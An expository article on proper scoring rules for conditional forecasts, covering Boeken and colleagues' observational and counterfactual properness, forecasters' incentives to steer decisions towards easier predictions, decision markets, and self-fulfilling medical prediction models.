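# Observational and counterfactual properness of scoring rules

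## How conditional forecasts are scored, and two ways to be correct

A scoring rule is a formula that assigns a score to a probability forecast once the outcome is known. Meteorologists first used such rules to judge weather forecasts, and economists use them to elicit people's beliefs. A rule is proper if forecasters maximize their expected score by reporting the distribution they believe, and strictly proper if every other report gives them a lower expected score.

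Many forecasts are conditional. A consultant tells a firm how likely each of two advertising campaigns is to succeed, or a climate panel gives a range of future temperatures for each emission scenario. The firm then runs one campaign and the world follows one emission path, so much of the forecast can never be checked against an outcome. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, NeurIPS 2025) divides properness into two kinds for this situation. Observational properness concerns whether the forecast is correct about actions that people may take after hearing it, while counterfactual properness concerns whether it is correct about actions they will certainly not take. The distinction builds on research on decision markets, where prices guide a choice, particularly Othman and Sandholm's 2010 analysis of the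 incentives of a forecaster whose report informs a decision.

### The Brier score

Take an event that either happens (y = 1) or does not (y = 0), and let f be the probability that the forecaster reports. The Brier score, which dates from 1950, is

S(f, y) = −(f − y)².

The best possible score is 0 and the worst is −1. A forecast of 0.7 earns −0.09 if the event happens and −0.49 if it does not. When the true probability is p, the expected score is −p(1 − f)² − (1 − p)f², and multiplying this out gives

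−(f − p)² − p(1 − p).

The report f appears only in the squared term, which is zero at f = p and negative everywhere else. Therefore, only honest reporting maximises the expected score, which makes the Brier score strictly proper.

The divergence, (f − p)², is how much lower a forecast's expected score is than that of the correct forecast. The entropy, p(1 − p), is minus the expected score of a correct forecast and measures how hard the outcome is to predict. It is 0.25 for an even chance, which is the maximum, 0.1875 for a one-in-four chance, and 0 for a certainty. Every scoring rule has an entropy and a divergence in this sense. For the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, they are the Shannon entropy and the Kullback–Leibler divergence from information theory.

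Sign conventions for scores differ. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2004) treats scores as rewards and calls a rule proper relative to a class of distributions if, for every true distribution in the class, no report from the class has a higher expected score than the true distribution. Its Brier score adds the errors on "yes" and "no", so the expected score of a correct forecast is −2p(1 − p), twice the figure used here. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) treats scores as penalties, as most recent work does. Below, a higher score is always better.

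The classical argument treats p as given. As Boeken and colleagues point out, John McCarthy made this explicit in 1956, when he assumed that neither the forecaster nor the principal, who pays for the forecast, can influence the event. Under that assumption, the entropy contributes the same amount to the score of every report. The rest of the subject deals with cases where the assumption fails.

### Forecasts that change their own outcome

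Suppose a health authority reads a forecast f of the probability of a severe wave of infections, and intervenes if f exceeds 0.5. The wave has probability 0.25 with the intervention and 0.8 without it. No value of f is correct, because a forecast above 0.5 triggers the intervention and is then too high, while with a forecast of 0.5 or less the authority does not intervene and the forecast is too low. The numbers come from a talk by Boeken (2026), *Correct Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules in Performative Prediction*.

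The notation do(·), from Judea Pearl's theory of causality, marks a variable set by intervention. Computing the effect of do(F) means replacing whatever normally produces the forecast with the fixed value F and leaving every other mechanism in place. P(Y | do(F)) is then the distribution of the outcome Y that results from issuing F. Observing a high forecast is different from setting one, because an observed forecast may also be a sign that infections were already rising when the forecaster wrote it. A forecast F of Y is correct if F = P(Y | do(F)), that is, if F is a fixed point of the map from forecasts to the outcome distributions they cause.

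The health authority's map has no fixed point, so there is no correct forecast for a scoring rule to elicit. Under the Brier score, the forecaster's best report is exactly 0.5, with an expected score of −0.25, while the true probability is 0.8.

A forecast can influence an event and still be correct. If the authority intervened with probability f instead of switching at 0.5, the wave would have probability 0.8 − 0.55f, and a forecast of about 0.516 would match the resulting probability. For a yes-or-no event, any continuous response has such a fixed point. But a forecaster can't count on a continuous response, because decisions often depend on thresholds.

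A more dependable remedy is to forecast conditionally on the action. The forecaster reports 0.8 for the case without intervention and 0.25 for the case with it. Both numbers are correct, and they stay correct whichever way the authority reacts, because the forecast affects infections only by way of the authority's decision. Boeken and colleagues call this property forecast-invariance: given the action taken, the outcome distribution does not depend on the forecast. In symbols, with A for the action,

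P(Y | A, do(F)) = P(Y | A).

Their Theorem 1 gives the general condition in terms of a causal graph, which has an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. The theorem covers every causal model compatible with a given graph that contains the forecast F, the action A and the outcome Y. A correct forecast of Y given A exists in all of these models exactly when A d-separates F from Y, meaning that A blocks every path between them in the graph. This condition is also equivalent to forecast-invariance holding in every model, and to every model having a forecast that need only be correct for the actions that can occur.

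If A separates F from Y, then P(Y | A) is the same whatever the forecast, so reporting it is correct. For the converse, suppose some path of arrows leads from F to Y without passing through A. Boeken and colleagues build a self-defeating model on that path. They pick two different distributions, P0 and P1, and let the outcome follow P0 if the forecast gives P1 for at least one action, and P1 otherwise. The action is independent of the forecast and the outcome, and every action is possible. A forecast that gives P1 for some action is wrong about that action, and a forecast that never gives P1 is wrong about every action.

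Without separation, the graph alone cannot guarantee a correct forecast in every model. A particular model may still have one, as the authority that responds in proportion shows for a forecast with no conditions attached. Separation also depends on what A includes. If a forecast of infections changes both official policy and the caution of private citizens, conditioning on policy alone leaves the other path open, so the forecaster has to condition on both. Boeken and colleagues concede that forecast-invariance may be hard to justify in practice.

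### Observational and counterfactual correctness

A firm is choosing between two campaigns. Campaign 0 succeeds with probability 0.5 and campaign 1 with probability 0.25, regardless of what anyone forecasts. A consultant reports F0 and F1 as the success probabilities of the two campaigns. The firm uses a decision rule to turn the report into a choice or into probabilities of choices, then runs one campaign and sees whether it succeeds. This example recurs throughout, with numbers that Boeken and colleagues adapted from Othman and Sandholm.

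Since the firm runs one campaign only, a report can be right about the campaign it runs and wrong about the other. The formal definitions follow this division. A conditional forecast F is

- observationally correct if F(Y | A=a) = P(Y | A=a, do(F)) for every action a with P(A=a | do(F)) > 0;
- counterfactually correct if the same equation holds for every action a with P(A=a | do(F)) = 0;
- correct if it is both.

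An ordinary conditional probability has no definite value when its condition has probability zero. Boeken and colleagues therefore interpret P(Y | A=a, do(F)) as the distribution of Y that would result if someone imposed action a after the forecaster issued F. For the idle campaign, this distribution describes how it would have done had the firm run it.

Which actions are observed depends on the forecast. Suppose the firm always runs the campaign with the higher reported chance of success. The table gives five possible reports.

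| Report (F0, F1) | Campaign the firm runs | Observationally correct | Counterfactually correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.25) | 0 | yes | yes |
| (0.5, 0.1) | 0 | yes | no |
| (0.7, 0.25) | 0 | no | yes |
| (0.2, 0.25) | 1 | yes | no |
| (0.2, 0.6) | 1 | no | no |

The report (0.2, 0.25) is accurate about the campaign that the firm goes on to run but wrong about campaign 0, and no later observation will reveal the error. That error led the firm to choose the worse campaign, and a consultant may have reasons to make it on purpose.

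The terms "observational" and "counterfactual" can also distinguish the outcome distribution among cases where people took an action, P(Y | A=a), from the interventional distribution that would follow if someone imposed the action, P(Y | do(A=a)). The two distributions are the same when there is no confounding, meaning that no common cause influences both the action and the outcome.

### Properness relative to a class of models

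A conditional scoring rule S(F, a, y) assigns a score based on the whole report F, the action a and the outcome y. The simplest such rule applies an ordinary scoring rule to the forecast for the action taken. With the Brier score, a consultant whose client runs campaign 0 receives a score of −(F0 − y)². The expected score of a report is the average of S(F, a, y) over P(A, Y | do(F)), the distribution of actions and outcomes that results from issuing the report.

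The principal does not know which causal model is the true one. If she did, she could pay 1 for the report (0.5, 0.25) and 0 for any other, and she would learn nothing from the answer. A useful rule has to work across a whole class of models, and the definitions are relative to such a class. A conditional scoring rule is

- observationally proper if, in every model of the class, some forecast with the highest expected score is observationally correct, and observationally strictly proper if all such forecasts are;
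- counterfactually proper if, in every model of the class, some forecast with the highest expected score is counterfactually correct, and counterfactually strictly proper if all such forecasts are.

Wherever a correct forecast exists, a rule that gives every report the same score is weakly proper in both senses, since all reports tie for the highest score. Boeken and colleagues set constant rules aside for this reason. But even weak observational properness requires an observationally correct forecast in every model of the class. If the class consists of all the models of some causal graph, Theorem 1 applies, and no rule can be proper in this sense unless the action separates the forecast from the outcome.

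A decision rule has full support if every action keeps a positive probability whatever the consultant reports. For example, the firm might follow the report 99 times in 100 and otherwise draw a campaign at random. Because no action then has probability zero, the condition for counterfactual correctness covers no cases, and every report meets it. Even a scoring rule that rewards only the report (0.9, 0.9) counts as counterfactually strictly proper, so the label is uninformative in this setting. Only observational properness matters, because under full support an observationally correct forecast is correct about every action. The caption to a pair of plots in the appendix of Boeken and colleagues describes the Brier score as counterfactually improper under two decision rules, one of which has full support. By their own definition, the Brier score cannot be counterfactually improper under the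 full-support rule, and its failure there is purely observational.

The other consequence is that a rule can have the weak versions of both properties without giving a correct forecast the highest expected score. Boeken and colleagues call a rule proper when it is observationally and counterfactually proper, and treat this as equivalent to the expected score being highest at a correct forecast, but the equivalence does not hold for the weak versions. Suppose the firm runs campaign 0 whatever the consultant says, and consider a rule that gives a score of 1 to the reports (0.5, 0.9) and (0.7, 0.25), and 0 to every other report, regardless of the outcome. The rule is observationally proper relative to this model because (0.5, 0.9) has the highest expected score and is right about the campaign that the firm runs. It is also counterfactually proper because (0.7, 0.25) has the same expected score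 and is right about the idle campaign. But neither report is right about both campaigns, and a consultant who honestly reports (0.5, 0.25) scores 0.

The rule is artificial, and only a principal who knows the true probabilities could write it down. But it shows that a rule can meet both weak guarantees without any single top-scoring forecast being correct in both senses. This cannot happen if either guarantee is strict. For example, if every top-scoring forecast is observationally correct and at least one is counterfactually correct, then that one is correct in both senses. Earlier papers on decision markets call this combination, strict on the observed side and weak on the unobserved side, "quasi-strictly proper". If both guarantees are weak, one has to check separately that some top-scoring forecast satisfies both.

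### The baseline: a forecast without influence

Keep the firm that always runs campaign 0, and score the consultant with the Brier score. The report changes neither the choice nor the chances of success. Its expected score is

−(F0 − 0.5)² − 0.25,

and F1 does not appear in it. The highest value, −0.25, goes to every report with F0 = 0.5, whether F1 is 0.25 or 0.9. All of these reports are right about campaign 0, so the Brier score is observationally strictly proper here. One of them, (0.5, 0.25), is also right about campaign 1, which makes the score counterfactually proper. It is not counterfactually strictly proper, because (0.5, 0.9) does just as well.

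No scoring rule can also pin down F1 when the firm always runs campaign 0. If two firms both do this with the same chance of success, but campaign 1 would succeed with probability 0.25 at one and 0.9 at the other, the observable record has the same distribution at both. Any payment based on the report, the action and the outcome then has the same expected value at both firms, so the same reports score highest. A report gives only one value for F1, so it cannot be right about campaign 1 at both firms. For a rule to be even weakly counterfactually proper across all possible values of campaign 1's chance, its top-scoring reports must include every value of F1. The Brier score meets this condition because its expected value here does not depend on F1, and no rule can do better in this setting. A rule that favoured one value of F1 would fail for most firms.

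Theorem 7 of Boeken and colleagues covers the general case without influence. Let the actions occur with fixed probabilities that the forecast does not affect, and apply an ordinary scoring rule to the tested part of the report. If the ordinary rule is proper, some top-scoring conditional forecast is correct in both senses. If it is strictly proper, the conditional version is also observationally strictly proper. The proof is a weighted average. Say the firm runs campaign 0 with probability 0.7 and campaign 1 with probability 0.3, by a lottery that ignores the report. The expected Brier score is then

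0.7 × [−(F0 − 0.5)² − 0.25] + 0.3 × [−(F1 − 0.25)² − 0.1875].

Each bracket is largest when the consultant reports the true probability. Since the weights are fixed, the consultant maximises the sum by maximising each bracket separately, which gives a total of about −0.231. An action with weight zero adds nothing to the sum, so the consultant has no incentive to forecast its outcome carefully.

Statisticians face the same limit when they estimate how an outcome depends on background variables. Waghmare and Ziegel show that minimising the expected penalty under a strictly proper rule recovers the conditional distribution for almost every value of those variables, meaning that the estimate can be anything on a set of values with probability zero.

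A much older parallel is Bruno de Finetti's definition of conditional probability through bets that can be called off, which Gilio and Sanfilippo (2023) describe in *Subjective probability, trivalent logics and compound conditionals*. In the firm's case, the consultant names a price x and pays it for a ticket on the success of campaign 1. If the firm runs campaign 1, the ticket pays 1 on success and 0 on failure. If the firm runs campaign 0, the bet is off and the consultant gets x back. The net gain on one ticket is H(E − x), where H is 1 if the firm runs campaign 1 and 0 if it does not, and E is 1 for success and 0 for failure.

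De Finetti had a second test of the same kind, which replaces the bet with a squared penalty. For a single ticket, the penalty given by Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane in *Dominating countably many forecasts* (2014) reduces to H(E − x)². Apart from the sign, this is the Brier score for campaign 1, counted only when the firm runs campaign 1. De Finetti used both tests to define coherence. A set of prices is coherent if no finite combination of the bets loses for certain, and a set of forecasts is coherent if no rival set is sure to incur a smaller total penalty. He proved that the two tests lead to the same forecasts. *Proper scoring rules, dominated forecasts, and coherence* (2009), an earlier paper by the same three authors, gives conditions under which other strictly proper rules can replace the squared penalty.

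If the consultant is sure that the firm will not run campaign 1, the condition H has probability zero, and Schervish and colleagues note that neither test then restricts the conditional forecast. The baseline leaves F1 free in this way. Gilio and Sanfilippo use a stricter version of coherence, which considers only the cases where the bet stands and requires the price to lie between 0 and 1. That excludes a price of 1.3 but allows both 0.9 and 0.25. Coherence only requires a person's own numbers to be consistent with each other, so the consultant cannot use it to learn how campaign 1 would have fared if the firm had run it.

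De Finetti's formulas have no term that lets the quoted price change the probability of the condition, and the baseline likewise has constant weights on the two brackets. If the firm reads the report before it chooses, those weights become functions of F0 and F1. The consultant's report then determines which bracket counts, and the brackets have different maximums. A correct forecast earns −0.25 on campaign 0 and −0.1875 on campaign 1.

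## An adviser who steers the choice towards the easier prediction

Suppose the firm now reads the report and runs whichever campaign has the higher forecast. Othman and Sandholm call this the max decision rule. The consultant still receives the Brier score for the campaign that the firm runs, so the expected score of a report (F0, F1) is

- −(F0 − 0.5)² − 0.25 if F0 is higher, because the firm then runs campaign 0;
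- −(F1 − 0.25)² − 0.1875 if F1 is higher, because the firm then runs campaign 1.

This is Example 4 in Boeken and colleagues. An honest consultant reports (0.5, 0.25), and the firm runs campaign 0. The expected score is −0.25, the highest possible for any report that leads to campaign 0. But the report (0.2, 0.25) leads to campaign 1 and has a higher expected score, −0.1875.

The best reports are those with F1 = 0.25 and a lower F0, such as (0, 0.25) and (0.2, 0.25), along with (0.25, 0.25) if the firm settles ties in favour of campaign 1. Each earns −0.1875. They are all right about campaign 1, which the firm runs, but wrong about campaign 0, which would succeed half the time. In this model, the Brier score is observationally strictly proper but not even weakly counterfactually proper.

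Steering means misreporting a forecast to change which action the principal takes. Boeken explains that the consultant has an incentive to steer because a strictly proper score rewards moving the firm towards the campaign whose result is easier to predict. A result with a one-in-four chance is easier to predict than one with an even chance.

If F1 is held at 0.25 and F0 rises from zero, the expected score stays at −0.1875 until F0 reaches 0.25, where the firm switches to campaign 0 and the score drops to −0.3125. The score then rises to −0.25 at the honest value of F0, 0.5, and falls to −0.5 at F0 = 1. A consultant who starts from (0.2, 0.25) gains nothing from small corrections to F0, and loses a good deal once a correction is large enough to change the firm's choice.

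Steering doesn't require precision either. Any report with F1 above F0 scores better than the honest report if F1 is strictly between 0 and 0.5. For example, (0.45, 0.46) scores about −0.232, even though F0 is nearly right and F1 is greatly exaggerated. Understating F0 gives a better score than exaggerating F1, because the firm never tests F0.

Boeken and colleagues also describe a forecaster who predicts a terrible traffic jam on a road where jams are hard to predict, so that all the cars take another road where jams are easier to predict. Say the chance of a jam is 0.5 on Route A and 0.9 on Route B, and drivers choose the road with the lower forecast. If the forecaster is honest, drivers take Route A and the forecaster scores −0.25. If the forecaster reports 0.95 for Route A and 0.9 for Route B, drivers take Route B and the forecaster scores −0.09. If Route B had the lower chance of a jam,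 honest forecasts would send drivers there anyway. When people choose the action with the best forecast, honest forecasts already lead them to the best action, so a lie that changes their choice cannot make them better off.

The consultant in the main example has no stake in which campaign the firm runs. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) studies experts who have a stake in the decision, and notes that Othman and Sandholm assume they have none. In Boutilier's example, a mayor holds a ceremony in the park or in a banquet hall, depending on the forecast chance of rain, and the weather forecaster may get a small kickback from the hall's owner. Suppose the mayor rents the hall if the forecast is above 0.4, and the forecaster believes the chance of rain is 0.35. Reporting just over 0.4 lowers the expected Brier score by about 0.0025, so a kickback worth more than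 that is enough to tempt the forecaster.

If the mayor knows the size of the stake, she can use Boutilier's remedy, which is to take a proper score and subtract what the forecaster gains from the decision. The payment and the stake then add up to a proper score. This works because her decision doesn't affect whether it rains, and she can test every forecast. The consultant's stake in the firm's decision, by contrast, comes from the score itself and equals the gap between the two entropies, 0.0625. The firm cannot subtract that amount without information about the success rates, which is what it is asking the consultant for.

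### When steering pays

An adviser gains by steering if another action has lower entropy than the one that would be chosen after honest reports, and if the adviser can get that other action chosen while reporting correctly on it. Under the max rule, the second condition is usually easy to meet. The consultant reports the true chance for the campaign that is easier to predict and a lower number for the other.

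For the Brier score, the first condition has a simple form. Let p0 be the success rate of the better campaign and p1 that of the worse one. The difference between their entropies is

p0(1 − p0) − p1(1 − p1) = (p0 − p1)(1 − p0 − p1).

The first factor on the right is positive, so the worse campaign is easier to predict if and only if the two success rates add up to less than 1. In the main example they add up to 0.75.

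With success rates of 0.8 and 0.3, the sum is 1.1. An honest report leads to campaign 0 and an expected score of −0.16, while the best report that leads to campaign 1 has an expected score of −0.21, so the consultant has no reason to steer. Every report with F0 = 0.8 and F1 below 0.8 is now a best report, including the honest one, so the Brier score is counterfactually proper relative to this model.

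Whether the Brier score is safe to use therefore depends on the class of models. A firm that knows each of its campaigns succeeds at least half the time can use it safely, since the two success rates then add up to at least 1. If no campaign succeeds more than half the time, steering raises the adviser's expected score whenever the success rates differ, apart from a complication when one of them is zero. A company choosing among long shots, such as early research projects, faces this problem. A principal who picks the option with the lowest risk of a rare accident avoids it, because the safest option is also the easiest to predict.

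The consultant's gain can be tiny compared with the firm's loss. Suppose the two campaigns have success rates of 0.9 and 0.05, so their entropies are 0.09 and 0.0475. If the consultant reports (0.04, 0.05), the firm chooses the second campaign, and its chance of success falls from 0.9 to 0.05. The consultant's expected score rises by 0.0425.

The problem gets worse with more options. With ten campaigns, the consultant does best by steering the choice to the one whose success rate is furthest from one half. If one campaign has a 2 percent chance of success, the consultant gains by steering towards it unless another has a chance below 2 percent or at least 98 percent. To do this, the consultant reports the true chance for the 2 percent campaign and a lower number for every other campaign.

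Steering requires the consultant to be pessimistic about every campaign. In the report (0.2, 0.25), the most promising campaign has a one-in-four chance. The scoring rule has no safeguard against such steering, but a firm with independent grounds for expecting better may become suspicious, or decide to run no campaign at all, and the consultant then loses the benefit of the easier prediction.

Ties matter if the easier campaign has no chance of success. Suppose campaign 0 succeeds with probability 0.5 and campaign 1 with probability 0. Campaign 1 is certain to fail, so a correct forecast of its result would earn the top score of 0. But a forecast of 0 can't be higher than the forecast for campaign 0, so the consultant can at most make the two equal by reporting (0, 0). If the firm settles ties in favour of campaign 1, (0, 0) is the single best report, and its forecast for the campaign the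 firm runs is correct.

If ties go to campaign 0, the consultant has to report a small positive chance for campaign 1 to get it chosen. The report (0, 0.01) earns −0.0001, but (0, 0.001) earns more, and no report is best. There is also no best report if the firm breaks ties by tossing a coin. In both cases the Brier score is not observationally proper relative to any class that includes this model, because properness requires a best report that is correct. Boeken and colleagues define the firm's choice as the action with the highest forecast and do not say how ties are broken, but this does not affect their verdict with rates of 0.5 and 0.25.

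The Brier score remains observationally strictly proper under the max rule for all pairs of positive success rates. Each campaign has a maximum expected score, which the consultant reaches only by forecasting that campaign correctly. Under the max rule, the consultant can always achieve the higher of the two maximums. Other decision rules can make this impossible, and Theorem 2 of Boeken and colleagues concerns the resulting observational errors.

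### No rule can pin down the rejected campaign

The Brier score fails here even in the weak sense, since no best report is right about campaign 0. Some other scoring rule might make an honest report one of the best. But no rule can ensure that every best report is right about the campaign the firm rejects, so no rule can be counterfactually strictly proper.

Suppose one firm has success rates (0.8, 0.3) and another has (0.8, 0.4). As in the baseline, a report that leads both firms to run campaign 0 has the same expected score at both, whatever the scoring rule. But reports that lead to campaign 1 can have different expected scores at the two firms, so a report that is best at one may not be best at the other.

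A counting argument supplies the missing step. Suppose each campaign has three possible success rates, which gives nine firms, and some rule is counterfactually strictly proper for all nine. Pick one best report for each firm. Each report leads to one of two campaigns, so at least five of the nine lead to the same campaign, say campaign 0. Since campaign 0 has only three possible success rates, two of these five firms must have the same rate for campaign 0 and different rates for campaign 1.

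Let F be the best report picked for the first of these two firms and G the one picked for the second. Both reports lead to campaign 0, so F earns the same amount at both firms, and so does G. F earns at least as much as G at the first firm, and G earns at least as much as F at the second. F and G therefore earn the same, so F is a best report at both firms. Strict counterfactual properness then requires F to be right about campaign 1 at both firms, which is impossible because campaign 1 has a different success rate at each.

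The proof allows the score to depend on the whole report in any way. It uses the max rule only to ensure that the report determines which campaign the firm runs, so it also covers every other decision rule that ensures this. The proof also requires the example to be forecast-invariant, meaning that the success rates stay the same whatever the consultant reports.

Boeken and colleagues credit Othman and Sandholm with first showing that scoring rules generally cannot be counterfactually strictly proper when a decision depends on the forecast. They also generalise Othman and Sandholm's Theorem 4, which limits the form a proper rule can take. Under the max rule, the forecast for the idle campaign may affect which campaign the firm runs, but the payment can depend only on the forecast for the one it runs.

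The two firms above show why. Suppose a rule makes honesty a best report at both. The reports (0.8, 0.3) and (0.8, 0.4) both lead to campaign 0, and each is honest at one of the firms. By the same argument as for F and G, the two reports must have the same expected score when campaign 0 succeeds with probability 0.8. The same comparison at nearby success rates shows that both reports must also receive the same payment for success and the same payment for failure, except at values of F0 where the highest attainable expected score has a kink. Even there, the expected score of an honest report does not depend on F1.

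The most a principal can hope for is what Othman and Sandholm call a quasi-strictly proper scoring rule. The Brier score lacks this property under the max rule, and switching to another familiar scoring rule doesn't help. In the main example, an honest consultant expects a logarithmic score of −0.693, while one who steers the choice expects −0.562.

Both rules fail because they are symmetric, meaning that the score stays the same if one swaps success and failure in both the forecast and the outcome. A symmetric, strictly proper rule has its highest entropy at a success rate of one half, and the entropy falls equally in both directions. The worse of two campaigns is therefore easier to predict whenever the two success rates add up to less than 1, as with the Brier score. Othman and Sandholm proved that no symmetric rule gives the consultant the right incentives under the max rule.

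Suppose the firm applies a single strictly proper rule to whichever campaign it runs. Honesty is optimal for the adviser in every case only if a correct forecast never earns less on a more successful campaign. The adviser's pay must therefore depend partly on the campaign's results.

Othman and Sandholm also considered decision markets, where several traders take turns revising a public forecast and the firm acts on the final version. Each trader receives the score of their own forecast minus the score of the one it replaced. Suppose the true success rates are 0.3 and 0.25, the last trader knows these rates, and the current forecast is (0.3, 0.05). Correcting the forecast to (0.3, 0.25) gains the trader nothing under the Brier score, because the firm runs campaign 0 and the trader hasn't changed the forecast for that campaign. If the trader instead raises F1 to 0.31, the firm runs campaign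 1. The new forecast for that campaign is off by 0.06, and the old one was off by 0.2, so the trader expects to gain 0.2² − 0.06², or about 0.036.

The same opportunity exists under any continuous, strictly proper rule if the two success rates are close enough. A trader who honestly corrects the forecast for the rejected campaign earns nothing, but by exaggerating slightly, the trader can get that campaign chosen and earn nearly the full value of the correction. Othman and Sandholm concluded that no scoring rule can give traders the right incentives in this kind of market under the max rule.

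### A worse choice with a better record

A firm that values only success is worse off when the consultant steers it towards the easier prediction, because its success rate falls from 0.5 to 0.25. Boeken and colleagues make this point in their Example 5, where the forecast is observationally correct but still leads to the wrong action.

The firm would not discover the steering from its records. Suppose it hires a consultant for 100 launches, each with the same two success rates. If the consultant is honest, the firm runs campaign 0 every time on a forecast of 50 percent, and about 50 launches succeed. If the consultant steers, the firm runs campaign 1 every time on a forecast of 25 percent, and about 25 succeed. Both consultants are well calibrated, meaning that events happen about as often as they forecast. But the one who steers has the better average Brier score, so a firm that compared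 their track records would keep that consultant over the honest one.

Accuracy can also hide harm when nobody has an incentive to mislead. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven et al., 2025) examines models that doctors use to decide whom to treat. These models predict a patient's outcome from characteristics such as the growth rate of a tumour. The forecasts are unconditional, in that they don't give separate probabilities for the patient with and without treatment. The distinction between observed and unobserved actions therefore applies to the decisions that follow, but not to the forecasts themselves.

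In the main example of van Amsterdam and colleagues, a hospital wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer, because the treatment has side effects. It uses its past records to build a model that predicts six-month survival, and decides to treat only patients with a good forecast. Patients with fast-growing tumours have worse forecasts, so they no longer receive radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy than slow-growing ones, so the hospital is treating the patients whose tumours respond less well.

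A hypothetical example shows how this can look like a success. Suppose half the patients have slow-growing tumours and a survival probability of 0.7 with or without treatment. The other half have fast-growing tumours and a survival probability of 0.5 if treated and 0.3 if not. The hospital used to treat everyone, so its model predicts 0.7 for the first group and 0.5 for the second. The hospital then starts treating only patients with a forecast above 0.6. Survival among patients with fast-growing tumours falls from 0.5 to 0.3, while survival among the others stays at 0.7.

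Medical researchers often judge such models by the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that the model gives a higher forecast to a randomly chosen survivor than to a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting half. In this example, the AUC rises from about 0.60 to 0.70 after the hospital adopts the model, because one of the two groups of patients now does worse.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises once doctors use it, and harmful if some group of patients fares worse than under the old policy. They study a simple case with two groups, where doctors used to treat everyone or no one and now treat only the group with the higher forecast. If the predicted outcome is a good one, such as survival, and the treatment doesn't reduce either group's chance of it, the model is always self-fulfilling. It is also harmful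 if doctors used to treat everyone and the treatment helped the group that no longer gets it. If they used to treat no one, a useful treatment benefits the group that now gets it, and the other group is unaffected. The AUC rises in both cases. The conditions for being self-fulfilling or harmful don't involve the model's accuracy on past data.

The AUC measures only how well a model ranks patients, so it is a weaker test than a proper scoring rule, which rewards correct probabilities. In the illustration, the model still predicts 0.5 for patients with fast-growing tumours when their survival rate is only 0.3, so checking its calibration would reveal a change. However, Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that a model that is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it is useless for making decisions. If the same forecast matches a group's survival rate under both the old policy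 and the new one, the new policy has not changed that rate.

Poor calibration after deployment can therefore mean that a model has changed patients' outcomes, for better or worse. The usual response is to update the model on recent data, which van Amsterdam and colleagues consider inadequate. In the illustration, an updated model would predict 0.7 and 0.3. Both forecasts would be right for the patients the hospital now sees, but the hospital would go on withholding radiotherapy from those who need it. A forecast conditional on treatment would give patients with fast-growing tumours a chance of 0.5 with radiotherapy and 0.3 without.

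Old records can also help catch a consultant who steers the firm's choice. If the firm ran campaign 0 in the past and it succeeded about half the time, a forecast of 0.2 will look wrong, even if the firm hasn't run the campaign since. A firm that has never run campaign 0 has no such evidence.

Even good records can become outdated once a forecast has ruled out an option. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes this risk for a treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to a patient's blood outside the body. The treatment is costly and often has complications, so a hospital might reserve it for patients whose predicted chance of survival is at least 10 percent. If a model predicts a lower chance for patients with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant, they no longer receive the treatment and more of them may die. The technology may later improve enough to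 save some of these patients, but the hospital won't find out as long as it follows the model.

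## Decision rules that make the observed forecast wrong as well

Under the max rule, the consultant can steer the firm to campaign 1 by understating F0 while reporting F1 accurately. But if the firm requires a minimum forecast before it will run a campaign, and the campaign's true chance is below that minimum, the consultant can only get it chosen by exaggerating its forecast, which the firm will then test.

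### A minimum forecast for campaign 1

Boeken and colleagues give such a rule in their Example 7. The success rates are still 0.5 and 0.25, and the consultant still receives the Brier score, but the firm runs campaign 1 only if F0 is at most 0.4 and F1 is at least 0.4. Otherwise it runs campaign 0. A firm might use this rule if it usually runs campaign 0 and wants to switch only when campaign 0 looks weak and campaign 1 looks good enough.

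The honest report (0.5, 0.25) leads to campaign 0 and an expected score of −0.25, and no other report that leads to campaign 0 does better. A report that leads to campaign 1 earns −(F1 − 0.25)² − 0.1875, as it did under the max rule, but F1 now has to be 0.4 or more. The best choice is exactly 0.4, which earns

−(0.4 − 0.25)² − 0.1875 = −0.0225 − 0.1875 = −0.21.

The consultant gives up 0.0225 by exaggerating and gains 0.0625 from the easier prediction.

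The best reports have F1 = 0.4 and any F0 from 0 to 0.4. They are all wrong about campaign 1, which the firm runs, and also about campaign 0, because F0 is at most 0.4 and the true chance is 0.5. The Brier score is therefore neither observationally nor counterfactually proper here, even in the weak sense. Boeken and colleagues see this as an extension of the self-defeating prophecy, because the firm runs the other campaign when F1 gets close to the truth.

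If the firm sets the minimum for F1 at 0.25 or less, the consultant can report 0.25 and still get campaign 1 chosen, so the tested forecast is correct again. With a minimum between 0.25 and 0.5, the consultant does best by reporting F1 exactly at the minimum, and the error grows as the firm raises the minimum. Above 0.5, the consultant loses more by exaggerating than the 0.0625 it gains, so honest reporting becomes optimal.

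With the minimum at 0.4, the consultant would promote campaign 1 even if it were certain to fail, because a forecast of 0.4 would score −0.16, while an honest report would lead to campaign 0 and score −0.25. If campaign 1's true chance p1 is below 0.4, exaggerating raises the expected score whenever the entropy of campaign 0 is greater than 0.16 + 0.2p1. When campaign 0 succeeds half the time, this holds for every p1 below 0.4.

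Unlike steering under the max rule, this kind of misreporting would be noticed by a firm that checked the calibration of its past forecasts. Over 100 launches of campaign 1 on a forecast of 40 percent, about 25 would succeed, which is about three standard deviations below the expected 40.

The error in the observed forecast can also be too small to notice. On a poster about the same work, Boeken and colleagues use a variant in which the event has probability 0.25 under action 0 and 0.8 under action 1. The decision rule chooses action 1 only if F0 is at least 0.5 and F1 is at most 0.775. The honest report (0.25, 0.8) leads to action 0 and an expected score of −0.1875, while reporting (0.5, 0.775) leads to action 1 and an expected score of about −0.161. The forecast for action 1 is then off by 0.025, a gap that would take roughly a thousand trials to reach two standard deviations. The forecast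 for action 0 is off by 0.25, but it goes untested because action 0 isn't taken. If the event is a success, the misreport helps the principal, because under the honest report the rule rejects the better action for having a forecast above 0.775.

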